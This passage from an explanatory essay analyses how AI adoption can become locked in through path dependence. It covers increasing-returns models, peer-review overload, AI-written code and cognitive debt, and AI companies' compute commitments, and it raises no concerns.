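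AI also improves, so g changes over time. If g rises from −0.2 to 0.1 while the surroundings are changing, people would eventually have adopted AI on merit, and an earlier subsidy only sped up adoption. A profession can therefore reach full adoption through a constructed need and later stay there on merit.

Car dependence is a familiar parallel. People bought cars because they were useful, and planners and businesses then put homes, shops and workplaces where drivers could reach them. Walking became less practical, and buses lost passengers and ran less often. A farmer far from any town might want a car however towns were built. For someone in a suburb built around driving, much of a car's value may come from distances that exist because other people drive. The number of cars on the road doesn't show how many owners are in each position.

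Roads and buildings also last longer than an accountant's deadlines. If half of the changes disappeared within fifty years of people giving up their cars, a charge would have to last about 66 years to bring the surroundings below the same tipping point of 0.4. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) made the related argument that industrial economies became locked into fossil fuels as technologies and institutions developed together.

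### Arthur's increasing returns

Economists had studied such loops for decades. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. A well-known example from the 1989 version of his article, reproduced in Puffert's *Path dependence*, compares two technologies.

| Number of previous adopters | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
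|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

People arrive one at a time and choose whichever option is worth more at that moment. The first person chooses A, which is worth 10, over B, which is worth 4. Each choice of A makes A slightly better for the next person, while B stays at 4, so nobody ever chooses B. After ninety people, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it.

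A subsidy for B of just over 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose it. After ninety adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 15, which is why Arthur argued that small taxes and subsidies often fail once a gap has opened. In the linear model, a charge just over 0.3 is always enough, because the surroundings can't change beyond e = 1. Arthur's adopters also keep what they chose, and the number of past adoptions can't fall. In this respect, his model resembles the case of surroundings that never revert.

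Chance has a larger role in another version, where half the people prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, so the lead shifts back and forth at first. With the numbers in the 1989 article, once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. The linear model has no random arrivals, and history affects it only through the starting values of x and e.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources of electricity. The rising cost acts as opposing feedback, as a negative r does.

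### Whether persistence shows a mistake

A choice that persists because of its history may still be a good one. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left for life because of a whim and loses nothing by it. A choice can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. They accept that both cases are common. They doubt that markets often settle on an inferior option when people could have recognised and feasibly achieved a better one, because anyone who notices such an error can profit by correcting it.

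They apply this to Arthur's two technologies. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, and everyone knows there will be more than thirty, then everyone can see that B will pay more, and will choose B. If adopters don't know this, a company that owns B can sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money from later ones.

The history of video recorders supports their case, because the early lead of Sony's Betamax did not lock in the market. VHS recorders went on sale in the United States about two years after Betamax but outsold it within months, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer.

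The evidence on keyboards is more disputed. Paul David, the economist who made the QWERTY keyboard famous as an example of lock-in, relied on experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout was far better. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments unreliable and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

The linear model is compatible with their objection because it contains only the difference between payoffs, not their levels. Suppose that in unchanged surroundings an accountant earns 1.0 without AI and 0.8 with it. In fully changed surroundings, these amounts could become 1.0 and 1.3, which would leave everyone better off than before AI, or 0.6 and 0.9, which would leave everyone worse off. Both versions have g = −0.2 and r = 0.5, so they have the same tipping point and stable states.

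Even in the second version, going back might not be worth it. If earnings change linearly with e and ε is 0.1 a year, accountants who all gave up AI would at first earn 0.6 instead of 0.9. They would need about 14 years to get back to 0.9 and about 39 years to make up the income they had lost. If they discount future income by more than about 3.3% a year, the later gains never make up for the early losses. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that staying with AI is then efficient, because the cost of switching is as real as any other.

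David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the cost of undoing a bad outcome may have been avoidable before the outcome occurred. The accountants could have gone on earning 1.0 if no subsidy had led them into AI. He also objected that Liebowitz and Margolis overlooked remedies by governments, which may be able to coordinate a change that private companies can't.

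Puffert adds that people rarely have good foresight about new technologies, so both buyers and sellers may back the wrong one. Who wins and who loses can also matter, even if the total is the same. In the worse version of the accountants' story, someone who can't or won't use AI falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. David himself held in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that dependence on history is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. So continued use of AI doesn't by itself show that people were wrong to adopt it, and they may have been wrong even if going back would now be too hard. The reply matters most for decisions that people have yet to make, while AI has barely changed the surroundings and staying out is still easy.

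### A clinic with too little use

The same structure can also keep a population using too little AI. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who have access to an AI scribe, which transcribes consultations and writes up the notes. A doctor can reject the scribe, use it to save time on notes while keeping the old timetable ("partial adoption"), or rebuild the timetable around it to see more patients ("genuine adoption").

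Rebuilding a timetable alone is hard because the booking system still follows the old template and the administrative staff have to treat the new appointments as exceptions. These problems ease, and larger benefits such as shorter waiting times appear, only when enough of the clinic has changed.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trap. Suppose partial adoption brings a doctor a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2. Genuine adoption brings a direct benefit of 2 at a cost of 4, for a net loss of 2, plus a share of the clinic's joint benefit. That share is close to zero when few doctors have rebuilt their timetables and close to 6 when they all have. A doctor who rebuilds alone is therefore about 4 worse off than colleagues who don't, but if everyone rebuilds, each gains about 4 instead of 2. Partial adoption by everyone and genuine adoption by everyone are both stable, provided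 that the former isn't enough to produce the joint benefit. The tipping point is where a doctor's share of the joint benefit reaches 4.

In the linear model, x would be the share of doctors who have rebuilt their timetables, and the trap is the stable state at x = 0. Either stable state can be the undesirable one. It was full adoption for the accountants in the worse version, and it is x = 0 for Ercole's doctors.

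Ercole also assumes that once enough doctors have rebuilt their timetables, disruption starts to fall and never rises again, because people forget the old routines. A pilot that passes this threshold and then fails still makes the next attempt easier. Permanent change therefore helps the clinic escape, whereas for the accountants it made a temporary charge useless. But a clinic that went back to its old booking template would probably bring back some of the old problems too.

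Failed attempts can also do harm by eroding trust. A hospital may promise doctors a share of the gains and then keep more for itself, and in the model the temptation to do so increases as the gains grow. Doctors who expect this won't rebuild their timetables, so there are no gains to share and the doctors have no reason to change their minds. Ercole suggests fixing the doctors' share in a contract and recruiting whole clinical teams, so that a team can pass the tipping point even when the rest of the hospital has not. In the grid simulations, clusters of constructors spread from a local majority in much the same way.

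It is less certain that the trap is as harmful as Ercole suggests. He has not calibrated the model to data, and his formula for each doctor's loss includes the benefits of genuine adoption but omits the losses from disruption along the way, which Liebowitz and Margolis would want to count. The model does give a practical reason to be careful with adoption figures, because every doctor in the trap uses the scribe and a hospital that counted users would report complete adoption.

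## When AI output creates work that people need AI to handle

In the linear model, r is the amount that fully changed surroundings add to AI's advantage. AI output could make r positive by creating work for other people. AI makes papers, job applications and code changes much easier to produce, so people produce more of them. Somebody still has to judge whether each one is any good, and that may take as long as before.

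The effort of writing used to keep out some weak papers, because few people spent months on a paper they expected to fail. Suppose that a paper now takes almost no effort to produce and has a 5% chance of acceptance, independently of the author's other papers. An author who submits five has a 23% chance of at least one acceptance, and an author who submits twenty has a 64% chance. The author therefore has a reason to submit all twenty, but reviewers then have to read them.

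If a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a month and 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a month. The journal can recruit more reviewers, let them read less carefully, give them AI tools or send fewer papers to review. If AI tools double the reviewers' speed, the backlog stops growing as long as 200 papers arrive each month, but if 300 arrive, it still grows by 100 a month.

A backlog also discourages authors, who wait longer and compete with more papers. AI review can weaken this opposing feedback by clearing the queue. The loop reinforces itself if faster review then makes producing papers with AI more rewarding.

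An institution's choice between AI checking and limits probably depends most on whether it can refuse items. A journal can return a paper unread and lose little if the paper was poor, but a company can't make attackers send fewer attacks. AI checking is also more attractive to an institution that profits from volume, as a software firm does from new features, or that can easily correct AI's mistakes. Limits suit institutions that know who sent each item and can turn away a few good ones without much harm.

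### Scientific papers and peer review

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, by the conference's programme committee, gives a figure of about 800 submissions for 2025 and 2026. This must mean 800 in each year, because the committee expected growth to bring 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027. The public list of 2027 submissions shows 1,665 papers, about double either previous year's total and more than the committee forecast.

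The STOC committee was concerned that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, and that these authors might then give talks at which they couldn't answer basic questions. For 2027, STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission under its authors' names, and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

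An author who understands a paper can probably record the talk in an afternoon, while someone who generated the paper from a few prompts has to learn the material first. Under the STOC video instructions, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all 1,665 videos would take at least 555 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them, so most of the extra work falls on authors.

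In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomes this friction but notes that the limit of five could hurt students whose adviser co-authors many papers, and that judging talks could disadvantage non-native English speakers. He also thinks AI can already generate a convincing video of an author, although doing so is too expensive for now. The rule may work less well once that cost falls.

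One of the rules STOC adopted to cope with AI-written papers makes submissions public, which also makes it easier to review them with AI. Reviewers who give a confidential manuscript to a chatbot may breach the authors' confidence. Publishing submissions removes this problem, and the committee gives that as a reason for the rule.

### Why limits per author often fail to stop the growth

Limiting how many papers each author can submit doesn't limit the number of authors. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). A limit of five papers per author would still allow that many people to submit 375,000 papers if each wrote alone.

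The machine-learning conference ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. STOC's committee reports that ICLR submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000. *Research paper overload* (Lemire, 2026) describes how arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited authors to two submissions a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October 2026. Submissions might have grown faster without the limits, so these figures don't show that the limits had no effect.

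Many of the additional papers come from newcomers. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language processing conferences, reports in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Since October 2026, it has limited the number of papers under review to what its reviewers can handle. Each submission must come with a qualified reviewer or chair, and papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places.

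That rule keeps the amount of checking in step with the number of papers. But a newcomer with a good paper may depend on luck, although the organisation plans to train new reviewers through mentoring. ICLR has a milder rule for newcomers, which limits each author to one paper that has no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members, but it also described many of them as excellent. It acknowledges that the rule could tempt established researchers to lend their names to papers they didn't work on.

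### Whether peer review needs AI

AAAI first recruited more people, tripling its programme committee to 28,000 members. Submissions roughly doubled, so there were fewer papers per member than the year before. But committee size doesn't measure expertise, and ICLR's organisers warn that early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experiments. Verma says these researchers already do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay.

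A randomised experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML suggests that reviewers could manage without AI in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) compares reviewers who were banned from using AI with reviewers who were allowed limited help from it. Permission to use AI made almost no difference to decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although it made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI anyway, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. AI could also save reviewers many hours without changing decisions.

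AI may be worth using for review even where submissions haven't grown. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 articles at BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. In the linear model, a journal that adopts AI for better reviews is responding to a positive g, and one that adopts it only to clear a backlog is responding to r.

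Most conference organisers have so far added AI to human review instead of replacing people. AAAI gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent to full review. The 2027 edition of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, also releases an AI review alongside the human ones.

Authors can also use AI to check their own papers before reviewers see them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that gives authors private feedback. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, but reviewers no longer had to find the errors that authors corrected.

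Enforcing a limit can itself require automation. An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work. These papers already looked poor, so the result is weak evidence about authors in general. In response to the wider problem, TMLR announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that some authors will have to pass an interview before full review, starting in January 2027. The journal will use an automated interviewer because it has too many papers for editors to conduct the interviews. TMLR had already introduced annual quotas for authors in June 2026 and an AI review of every paper's soundness in July.

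### Proofs that experts can't read unaided

The strongest evidence that people need AI to handle AI output comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-unproven statement about how hard it is to approximate the answers to some optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". Important claims were scattered through the text, and she asked OpenAI's model Astra to put them together.

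Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody has understood it. But Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may have entered a slightly different theorem into Lean from the one they intended. He expects that people will eventually read, understand and rewrite the proofs.

Moshkovitz needed AI because of how the proof was written. OpenAI could have supplied a clearer paper, since Fortnow got a better version of the same proof by asking Claude for one. The STOC call for papers makes authors responsible for clarity by allowing the committee to reject a paper without full review if its explanation is too opaque. If proofs were written clearly, readers would need AI less often, though they might still want it for very long or unusual ones.

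### Job applications

By Walker's count, applications per hire have nearly tripled since early 2021. At five minutes per application, reading them would now take about 24 hours per hire, up from about 8. An employer can still pay someone to do that, so at this average volume AI is cheaper but not required. A company that receives thousands of applications for one post has less choice unless it limits the number of applications. The ratio also rises when companies hire fewer people, so AI isn't responsible for all of the increase.

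Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that many companies use AI to initially screen candidates, and some use it for the first interview. He thinks AI would read statements, papers and recommendation letters more thoroughly than university departments do, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about letting it. Many recommendation letters now also seem to be AI-generated, which makes them less informative. An employer who can't trust written material has a reason to talk to candidates, which may be why so many recruiters in the Greenhouse poll had added a human interview.

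A group of theory faculty has proposed that departments hiring academics consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Fortnow repeats a saying that deans "can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers themselves. If departments stopped counting papers, authors would have less reason to submit so many to conferences.

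Companies have less control over applicants. Each applicant gains by applying to more jobs, but if everyone does so, nobody's chances improve and recruiters have more to read. An employer can close a vacancy after 200 applications, but the applicants it turns away will apply elsewhere. A job site could reduce the total by limiting how many applications each person sends in a week. The limit would also hurt people who need to apply widely, and a site that earns money from traffic may not want to impose it.

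### AI-written code

At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer tripled in a year. If reviewers read at the same speed and check everything as carefully as before, they need three times as many hours. An average AI review there costs $15 to $25, the same as 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The review is worth its cost only if it saves the approving engineer more time than that or catches mistakes that would cost more later.

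A software company pays for both writing and checking its code, unlike an author who leaves the checking to unpaid reviewers, so it can compare the value of another feature with the full cost of adding it. Managers could require smaller changes or insist that engineers explain any code they submit, much as STOC requires authors to explain a paper. The company would then release fewer features, and it might lose customers to a rival that releases more.

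Most companies therefore seem able to do without AI review if they accept working somewhat more slowly. Given Murphy-Hill's survey, how much AI review helps is also uncertain. Reviewing by hand would become harder if people lost the skill to check code, or if the code were organised for AI agents to work on.

### Cyberattack and defence

Defenders can't limit the number of attacks they receive. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, though the count doesn't separate them from the rest.

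CyberScoop (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

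More cyberattacks don't necessarily create proportionally more work for defenders, because a single software update can block every later attempt to exploit the same flaw. Peer reviewers' work does grow with the number of papers, since each one takes time to read. How quickly defenders respond may matter more than how many attacks they face, because they have to install the update before attackers use the flaw. AI may help them install it in time or sort through alarms.

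The agency's view suggests that most organisations don't yet need AI for defence, although it covers only attacks that the agency knows about. Some attackers may still get past ordinary precautions, and people in a large organisation may be too slow to respond to them without AI. The organisation couldn't stop those attackers by setting rules of its own.

### Why people keep delegating when everyone would gain by checking

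Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the choice between checking AI output and using it with little or no scrutiny. The payoff from a way of working is

U(n) = P(n)/C + k·n

where n is the number of people who work that way, P is the quality of the result and C is the effort it takes. The last term is the benefit of doing the same as others, with k in place of Hila's r. Delegating without checking pays at first because it takes little effort. Beyond a threshold n†, quality falls as more people do it, because errors spread and people become less able to spot them. Hila's printed condition has quality falling at every level of use, but the accompanying explanation allows it to rise until n†.

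Falling quality isn't enough to create a dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that n is the share of people who delegate without checking, and k = 1. Delegating takes an effort of 2 and produces a quality of 10 until n reaches 0.3, after which quality falls steadily to 3 when everyone delegates. Checking takes an effort of 3 and produces a quality of 12, for a payoff of 4.

If the payoff from checking stays at 4, delegation spreads until its payoff also falls to 4, which happens when about 63% of people delegate. Nobody is then worse off than if everyone had checked. Falling quality acts as opposing feedback that stops delegation from spreading further.

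Now suppose that delegation also hurts people who check, because they have to work through other people's errors. If their effort rises steadily from 3 to 8 as n goes from 0 to 1, the payoffs become:

| One person's choice | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 4 | 1.5 |
| Delegate | 5 | 2.5 |

Delegating is now the better choice whatever others do, so everyone delegates and gets 2.5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Peer review resembles it when careless submissions take up reviewers' time, leaving careful authors with worse reviews. A software company can avoid much of the problem because it has to deal with its own engineers' errors.

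In this example, people delegate because each of them still benefits from it, although Hila calls the outcome sociotechnical lock-in. They would end up delegating from any starting point, so there is only one stable state and no hysteresis. A penalty on unchecked work could change this if it exceeded about 2.6, the largest advantage of delegating at any value of n, but delegation would spread again if the penalty ended.

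In Hila's account, disclosure of AI use works differently in small groups. Each member does best by matching the others, so full disclosure and no disclosure are both stable, though full disclosure is better for everyone. A temporary rule might be enough to move such a group from no disclosure to full disclosure, just as Swedish drivers had no reason to return to the left once everyone drove on the right. Hila also considers a population in which a minority keeps checking, but has no data on which outcome is most likely.

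### Rules that work without detecting AI

A rule changes people's behaviour only if someone can enforce it. At ICML, 36.5% of survey respondents who were allowed limited AI help admitted at least one prohibited use. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a rule that allows such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work.

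Organisers can enforce a limit on submissions without knowing who used AI, because they only have to count papers. ACL Rolling Review can also check whether a paper comes with a qualified reviewer. These rules treat a careless paper written by hand the same way as one from a chatbot, which makes sense if the problem is the demand on reviewers' time. They also leave authors free to use AI for work they understand and can explain.

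## Software, data centres and contracts built around AI

Code, contracts and buildings last longer than a backlog of papers, which disappears once reviewers have dealt with it. If a company's staff find a cheap coding agent's code hard to maintain by hand, the company has a reason to keep paying for the agent until that code is replaced, even if the price triples.

A change's durability matters only if the change also favours AI, which corresponds to a positive r in the linear model. A data centre may last for decades, but an accountant can still do the books by hand as well as before it opened.

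### Code that nobody on the team has read

Coding agents can write code faster than people can read it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents, mostly at large technology companies. One said that weekly changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and said of reading them, "People have started to give up." When such code breaks, some teams give the bug to an agent and then test its repair, which, according to the paper, increases dependence on AI. Only 54% of respondents to an accompanying survey rated this practice effective, the lowest figure for the twelve practices surveyed.

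*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) defines cognitive debt as a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One source described a ten-minute repair that becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The researchers suggest that developers who don't understand their system may rely on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, which would add to the debt, but they note that this loop "remains to be investigated". They chose sources that discuss cognitive debt, so the review can't show how common it is.

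*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find the errors without AI.

| Code | Share of errors found | Adjusted time per error |
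|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Using the chatbot increased the time participants took to find errors by about 28%, but never having seen the code increased it much more. Programmers have always had to work on unfamiliar code, since colleagues write most of a large system. Agents could make this normal even for code that a programmer submitted the day before. The programs in the experiment were very short, though, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger ones.

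AI-assisted code needn't be harder for a newcomer to work on than other code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professionals. Developers first added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. New developers then extended that code without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality. Together, the two experiments suggest that the difficulty comes more from not having worked on the code than from anything AI does to it. But Borg and colleagues ran theirs in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the developers who used AI had worked on the code alongside it before passing it on.

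In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked 508 files that AI agents had created in 100 public projects. By January 2026, people had made 83% of the later changes to these files, compared with 93% for files that people had created. This seems to be evidence against dependence on AI, but the researchers identified agents by their account names, so a change made with AI but submitted from a programmer's own account would count as a person's. Agents' files also received fewer changes than people's, perhaps because they needed fewer or because programmers found them hard to understand and avoided them.

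### Whether agents make codebases suit agents

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, the March 2026 paper that calls coding agents niche constructors, relies on Anthropic's usage figures. Claude Code took an average of 21.2 actions per task without human help. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of its uninterrupted runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The paper attributes the increase partly to users' growing trust. That trust could lengthen runs even if the codebases had not changed, and the paper doesn't measure the codebases.

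A direct test would have people and agents attempt the same tasks on two versions of a program, one that agents had worked on and one that they hadn't. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the agent half of this test in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed working functions from real programs and had an agent rewrite the functions until the original tests passed. Then they gave the agent another task, either on its own version or on the human one.

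Patel and colleagues tested four AI models on four sets of tasks, and the models succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the difference better than the usual measures of messy code, which mostly failed to explain it.

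So the agents did not make these programs easier for themselves, but they could still have improved their performance relative to people's. The largest drop in an agent's success rate was from about 45% with human code to 32% with agent code. If people's success rate on the same tasks had fallen from 60% to 30%, the agent would have gone from 15 points behind people to 2 points ahead, despite doing worse itself. Nobody knows whether this happens, because people were not tested on the same tasks.

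Tidying code may help both people and AI agents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares clean and messy versions of the same programs on 33 tasks. Agents finished about as many tasks with either version but left a smaller footprint with clean code. The paper concludes that what makes code easier for people to maintain also appears to make it easier for agents to maintain.

Some parts of a codebase exist mainly for agents. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described writing instructions for agents and storing them with the code. People can also use these instructions if they record why a program works as it does. Other instructions compensate for a particular model's weaknesses. These can limit the performance of a better model, so teams have to remove them when one arrives. Such changes to the agents' environment can go out of date within months.

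One interviewee proposed keeping the instructions and tests but regenerating the code whenever it needs to change. The code would not be a lasting change to the environment, but the company might need AI more, because rewriting it all by hand would take too long.

### Websites and protocols for agents

Software companies also build ways for agents to use their products. For example, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and Borg and colleagues mention it as a common way to connect agents to other tools. Online shops can write listings that suit agents, and sellers on Etsy may have begun to do so.

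Such changes can make AI more attractive without making it harder to avoid. Suppose an airline lets AI agents book flights directly and keeps its website as it was. Customers with agents save time, and everyone else can book as easily as before. If most customers then use agents and the airline closes the website, the rest have to get an agent or choose another airline. The evidence from Etsy is about how well listings suit agents, so it doesn't show whether human shoppers find them harder to use.

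Keeping a working website costs little, so the airline may leave it running for years. But a new service that starts with only an agent interface has no older version to keep.

### Money committed before the demand is certain

Anthropic had made $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments when it filed for a stock-market listing in early November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Most of this is for computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half is due before the end of 2030.

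The company owes $70.7 billion of it in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, which is less than these payments alone, so Anthropic needs its sales to grow. Revenue was growing by about 47% a quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and may well cover the payments.

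Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about 24% of the total, is subject to conditions or termination rights. Much of the rest seems firm. An earlier prospectus put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, largely under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

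Other companies are borrowing to build. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. If the AI company's sales disappoint, the chip maker could lose both a customer and its investment.

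Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. They list path dependence among the ways AI could cause lasting environmental harm, and recommend that governments treat AI as infrastructure. A power station built for a data centre can run for decades, but it can also supply homes and factories if the grid connects it to them. It may therefore outlast the data centre without giving anyone a reason to use AI.

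### Suppliers who need to sell and users who need to buy

These commitments put pressure on AI companies and their investors to sell more AI, but they don't show that users can't work without it.

Suppliers that need more use of AI can still increase it, for instance by advertising, offering discounts or adding AI to software that people already have. Employers may also drive heavy use. AI companies measure and charge for use in tokens, which are fragments of text. Amazon dropped a leaderboard of the tokens its staff used, and Uber spent its AI budget in four months, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*. Both companies found that using more tokens didn't mean more output, though it would still have raised a supplier's sales.

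There is some evidence of pressure from users themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. When it tried to measure the effect again with newer tools, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers may have been the ones AI helped most, so METR considered its new estimate unreliable (METR, 2026).

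Some of these developers, though unwilling to work without AI, might still have finished their work by hand with more effort or less enjoyment. To show that they needed AI, a researcher would have to take it away and find that they couldn't finish the work, or could do so only with drawbacks their employer wouldn't accept. Even then, they might need AI because they had forgotten how to do the work or because their employer had raised its targets, and neither reason has much to do with a supplier's debts.

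### How unused capacity lowers prices

Unused data centres can increase the use of AI by lowering its price. Suppose a supplier must charge $1 for each report its AI writes to cover its costs, with 70 cents going to the building and chips and 30 cents to electricity and staff. If it sells fewer reports than it expected, it can't recover what it has already spent on the building and chips. Any price above 30 cents is then better than leaving the chips idle, so it might charge 50 cents.

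A firm that values a report at 60 cents would not buy it at $1 but will at 50 cents. It gains 10 cents, which is all it would lose by stopping. In the linear model, the lower price raises g but leaves r unchanged. Use has increased because the supplier misjudged demand, and the firm is no more dependent than before.

A supplier with a contract it can't cancel owes money for chips whether or not it uses them. This gives it a reason to lower prices and attract customers, even before the chips are switched on. But suppliers have no reason to lower prices while customers want more computing than they can provide. Investors who expect low prices may also stop funding new data centres.

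The firm becomes dependent only if it changes something else while reports are cheap. It might dismiss the people who used to write them, or promise clients a report every day instead of every month. If prices then rise again, whether the firm can go back depends on how long those changes last.

### How the physical surroundings could shrink

Chips last much less time than the buildings around them. If a data centre's chips each last five years and their ages are evenly spread, the centre loses a fifth of its original capacity each year once the owner stops replacing them. The owner may also scrap chips that still work, because newer ones do the same job with less electricity.

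Contracts end, though some of Anthropic's run until 2045. A company that leases computing can let the lease run out, while one that owns a data centre has to find a use or a buyer for it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would increase its risk of being left with capacity it can't use or sell.

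If lenders lost confidence in AI, suppliers might stop building data centres, end free services and raise prices to cover their costs. The firm that values a report at 60 cents would stop buying. But a bankrupt supplier's data centres would still exist, and a company that bought them for a fraction of their original cost could sell AI more cheaply than before. A crash could reduce the use of AI or increase it, depending on who ended up with the chips and how long the chips kept working.

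Software would shrink more slowly. If a bank's AI agents had rewritten its payment system, the bank would still have that code after its AI supplier failed, and might need it for another twenty years.

### Dependence on one supplier and dependence on AI

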